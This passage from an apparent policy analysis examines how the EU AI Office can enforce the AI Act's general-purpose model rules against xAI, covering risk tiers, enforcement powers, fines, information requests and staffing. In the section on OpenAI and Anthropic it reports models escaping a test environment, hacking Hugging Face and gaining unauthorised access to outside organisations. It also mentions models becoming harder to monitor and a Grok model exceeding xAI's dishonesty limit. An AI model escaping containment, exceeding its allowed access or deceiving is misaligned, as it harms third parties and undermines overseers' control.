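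Anthropic's and Meta's tiers are mostly verbal descriptions, while the institute's reviewers want measurable ones and the chapter calls for them. Gallagher objects that Anthropic attached no binding safeguards to the tiers in its compliance framework. Meta is more exact about hacking. A model that scores below a set threshold on a simpler group of challenges counts as moderate risk or lower, and one that scores above it is then tested on a harder group. Meta discloses no such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

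Even loose tiers help outsiders question a company about its models. If Anthropic released a model that could carry out a cyber-attack from start to finish, outsiders could identify the tier it had reached and ask what the company had done about it. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) covers Grok 4.5, which xAI released in July 2026. xAI's published framework at the time had no tier that outsiders could cite in the same way.

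## What the AI Office can do and has done since August 2026

Only the European Commission can force xAI to change its framework. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through the AI Office. xAI's duties under those rules began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

The leniency that the European Commission promised to new signatories covered only the year in between, so xAI can no longer rely on it.

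The AI Office spent that year holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discusses with companies how they assess and reduce their models' risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as a "first tool of choice" that will continue and may intensify. The formal powers are for cases that the talks don't settle.

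### The powers and the fines

| Step | Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 91 | Demand the documents that the Act requires, or any other information it needs |
| Evaluation | 92 | Test a model, itself or through independent experts, and demand access to it |
| Measures | 93 | Tell a company to comply with its duties or to add safeguards |
| Restriction or recall | 93 | Tell a company to limit a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it |
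| Fine | 101 | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The law sets part of this order. According to the Future of Life Institute's guide to the Act, the Commission can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, but it can do so to check compliance only if the company's information was insufficient. It can demand new safeguards only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. On the institute's reading, the Commission can impose a fine without taking the other steps first. A company that ignores a first request for information gets a second one, and risks a fine if it ignores that too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

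The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. At €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. The Act refers to the provider's turnover, so the maximum could be much higher if the Commission counts the whole of SpaceX rather than only the AI business.

There are four grounds for a fine:

- breaching a relevant provision of the Act;
- failing to answer a request for information, or giving a deficient answer;
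- refusing access to a model for an evaluation;
- failing to carry out a measure that the Commission has demanded.

Breaching the Code is not itself a ground for a fine, but the Commission uses the Code to assess whether companies that signed it comply with the Act. If the AI Office finds no risk tiers in xAI's full framework, it can't fine xAI for missing Measure 1.1, but it can ask how xAI assesses and reduces systemic risks, as Article 55 requires, without using tiers. xAI may still comply with the Act if it has a good answer, but the Commission may find a breach of Article 55 if the answer is poor. A misleading answer is a separate ground for a fine, and probably easier to prove.

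Companies that build products on Grok can complain to the AI Office about xAI, and people who work with xAI can use a confidential whistleblower tool. The tool may matter more in xAI's case because the June 2026 framework dropped the company's own promise of anonymous reporting. The Scientific Panel, made up of 60 independent experts, can also send the AI Office a formal alert if a simple majority agrees. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. The European Commission lists Samwald and Bengio, who helped write the Code, among the panel's members.

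### Which Grok models the rules cover now

The extension to 2 August 2027 applies only to models that companies placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, advises companies to work out which of their models qualify and to record their reasoning.

Grok 4, released in July 2025, qualifies if xAI offered it in the EU straight away. Grok Code Fast 1 came out a few weeks too late to qualify, so the Act's general duties on documentation and copyright have applied to it from the start, assuming a coding model counts as general-purpose. The safety duties may not apply to it at all.

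Grok 4.5 and 4.6 were released too late for the extension and very probably exceed the computing threshold, as Grok 4 did, so the AI Office can enforce the safety duties for them now. It is less clear whether the extension covers a release such as Grok 4.1. If xAI made it by training Grok 4 further, the company might argue that it is the same model and shares the extension.

None of this gives xAI much excuse for gaps in its framework. A company writes one framework for all its models, and needs it even if only one of them is covered. The extra time for Grok 4 mainly affects documents about that model, such as its Model Report.

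### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

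The requests became public two days later, and the reports differ on who received what. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about safety. The AI Office wanted to know:

- how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither a person nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
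- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Euractiv reports separately that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cites a Commission spokesman who said that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received questions on safety, security and how they train their models. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, an AFP report on a Commission statement of 1 September, also gives the total as more than 30.

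These accounts are compatible if most or all of the 30-odd companies received questions about copyright and training data, and a smaller group also received the safety questions. Mätzler's description of additional questions for some providers supports this reading. The total of more than 30 is therefore not the number of companies that the AI Office questioned about safety. The Commission's September list of signatories has only 22 companies, including xAI, so some of the recipients had probably signed no part of the Code.

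### Later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Euronews reported that both companies had voluntarily given documents to the AI Office (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026, summarised in Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

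In November, the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to a news report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The news report may describe a further round of questions or give a fuller account of the October ones.

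Euronews says the Commission is investigating the two companies, but that may overstate how far the Commission has gone. AFP, writing about the August requests, calls such requests a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

According to Constantin, some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports, however, that Virkkunen considers the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents. Her view is reasonable where an agent has broken into someone else's systems, because the harm is no longer confined to a laboratory.

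The answer will matter for xAI too, because the chapter's rule on acceptable risk also covers development. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office could enforce the Act for a Grok model on the market but might struggle to penalise xAI for what it did while testing that model before its release.

### What is known about xAI

The Commission has not named the companies that received the August requests. It would not confirm whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*. None of these reports says that xAI received or answered a request, or mentions an AI Act proceeding against it. xAI may still have received a request, since neither the Commission nor the company has to announce one.

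Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety questions did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. If xAI received none, the AI Office may already have known enough about its practices. If it received some, the AI Office may have wanted details that earlier talks had not covered. Neither case would be evidence of a breach, but the questions about outside evaluators would be awkward for xAI because its June 2026 framework doesn't say what access it gives them.

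xAI is also exposed on copyright and transparency, the subjects of the two chapters it left unsigned. The European Commission's *General FAQ* warns that a company that opts out of a chapter loses the Code's help in demonstrating compliance on that subject. On safety, the AI Office can compare xAI's documents with measures that xAI has accepted. On copyright it has no such list to work from, so it has more to ask about. The maximum fine is the same for both subjects.

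xAI's published training summary for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 helps with one of Virkkunen's two reasons for sending copyright requests, at least for those models and if xAI had published it by late August. Whether xAI had answered any informal questions about copyright is not public.

### The separate case over Grok's sexualised images

On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation concerning Grok, but the case is against X, Musk's social network, rather than xAI. It falls under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, rather than under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) refers to manipulated sexually explicit images, including some that may amount to child sexual abuse material. The Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks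 of building Grok into its platform in the EU, and whether it submitted the required risk assessment beforehand.

The AI Act and the Digital Services Act both use the term "systemic risks", but they use it differently. In the Digital Services Act, it covers harms from a very large platform, such as the spread of illegal content, and the duty to address them falls on X as the platform's operator. A decision against X under that Act would not establish that xAI's framework breaches the AI Act.

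JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* cites the Grok images as a reason to monitor safety controls continuously, but does not argue that the episode also falls under the chapter. That argument is possible because the chapter includes such images in its examples of further risks. It would be harder to show that the harm was systemic in the AI Act's sense, and that it came from a model with systemic risk rather than from a separate image generator.

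Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also directly banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced in advance. The AI Office enforces the Act's bans itself if one company provides both the system and the underlying model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform. Grok appears to meet both conditions. According to JURIST, breaches of the bans can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the limit for breaches of the rules on models.

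### Whether the AI Office can check what companies tell it

In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said the AI Office "has started enforcing these rules". This is a fair description, but the only steps reported so far under the rules for general-purpose models are requests for information, the mildest of the Office's formal powers.

An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, calls on the Commission to go further where necessary, using evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The signatories include the non-profits The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, two members of the European Parliament, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. They object that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results.

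With Grok Code Fast 1, outsiders could see that xAI had broken its own rule on dishonesty because the company had published both the limit and the model's score. xAI has since removed the limit. If a confidential version of the framework contains a new limit, only the AI Office can check whether xAI keeps to it.

The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit has 36, roughly one for each company that received a request in August (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In June, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). At the end of July, the Commission announced another 38 people to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds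 to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Even if all of them worked on advanced models, the total would be about half of what Pour Demain recommends, which is at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

The AI Office can get some help from the Scientific Panel and hire independent experts to evaluate models. The shortage of staff also matters less for reviewing documents than for testing models. An official can find out whether xAI's full framework contains measurable risk tiers by reading it, but the AI Office would need specialists, computing power and access to the model to repeat xAI's tests of whether Grok can help with a biological weapon.
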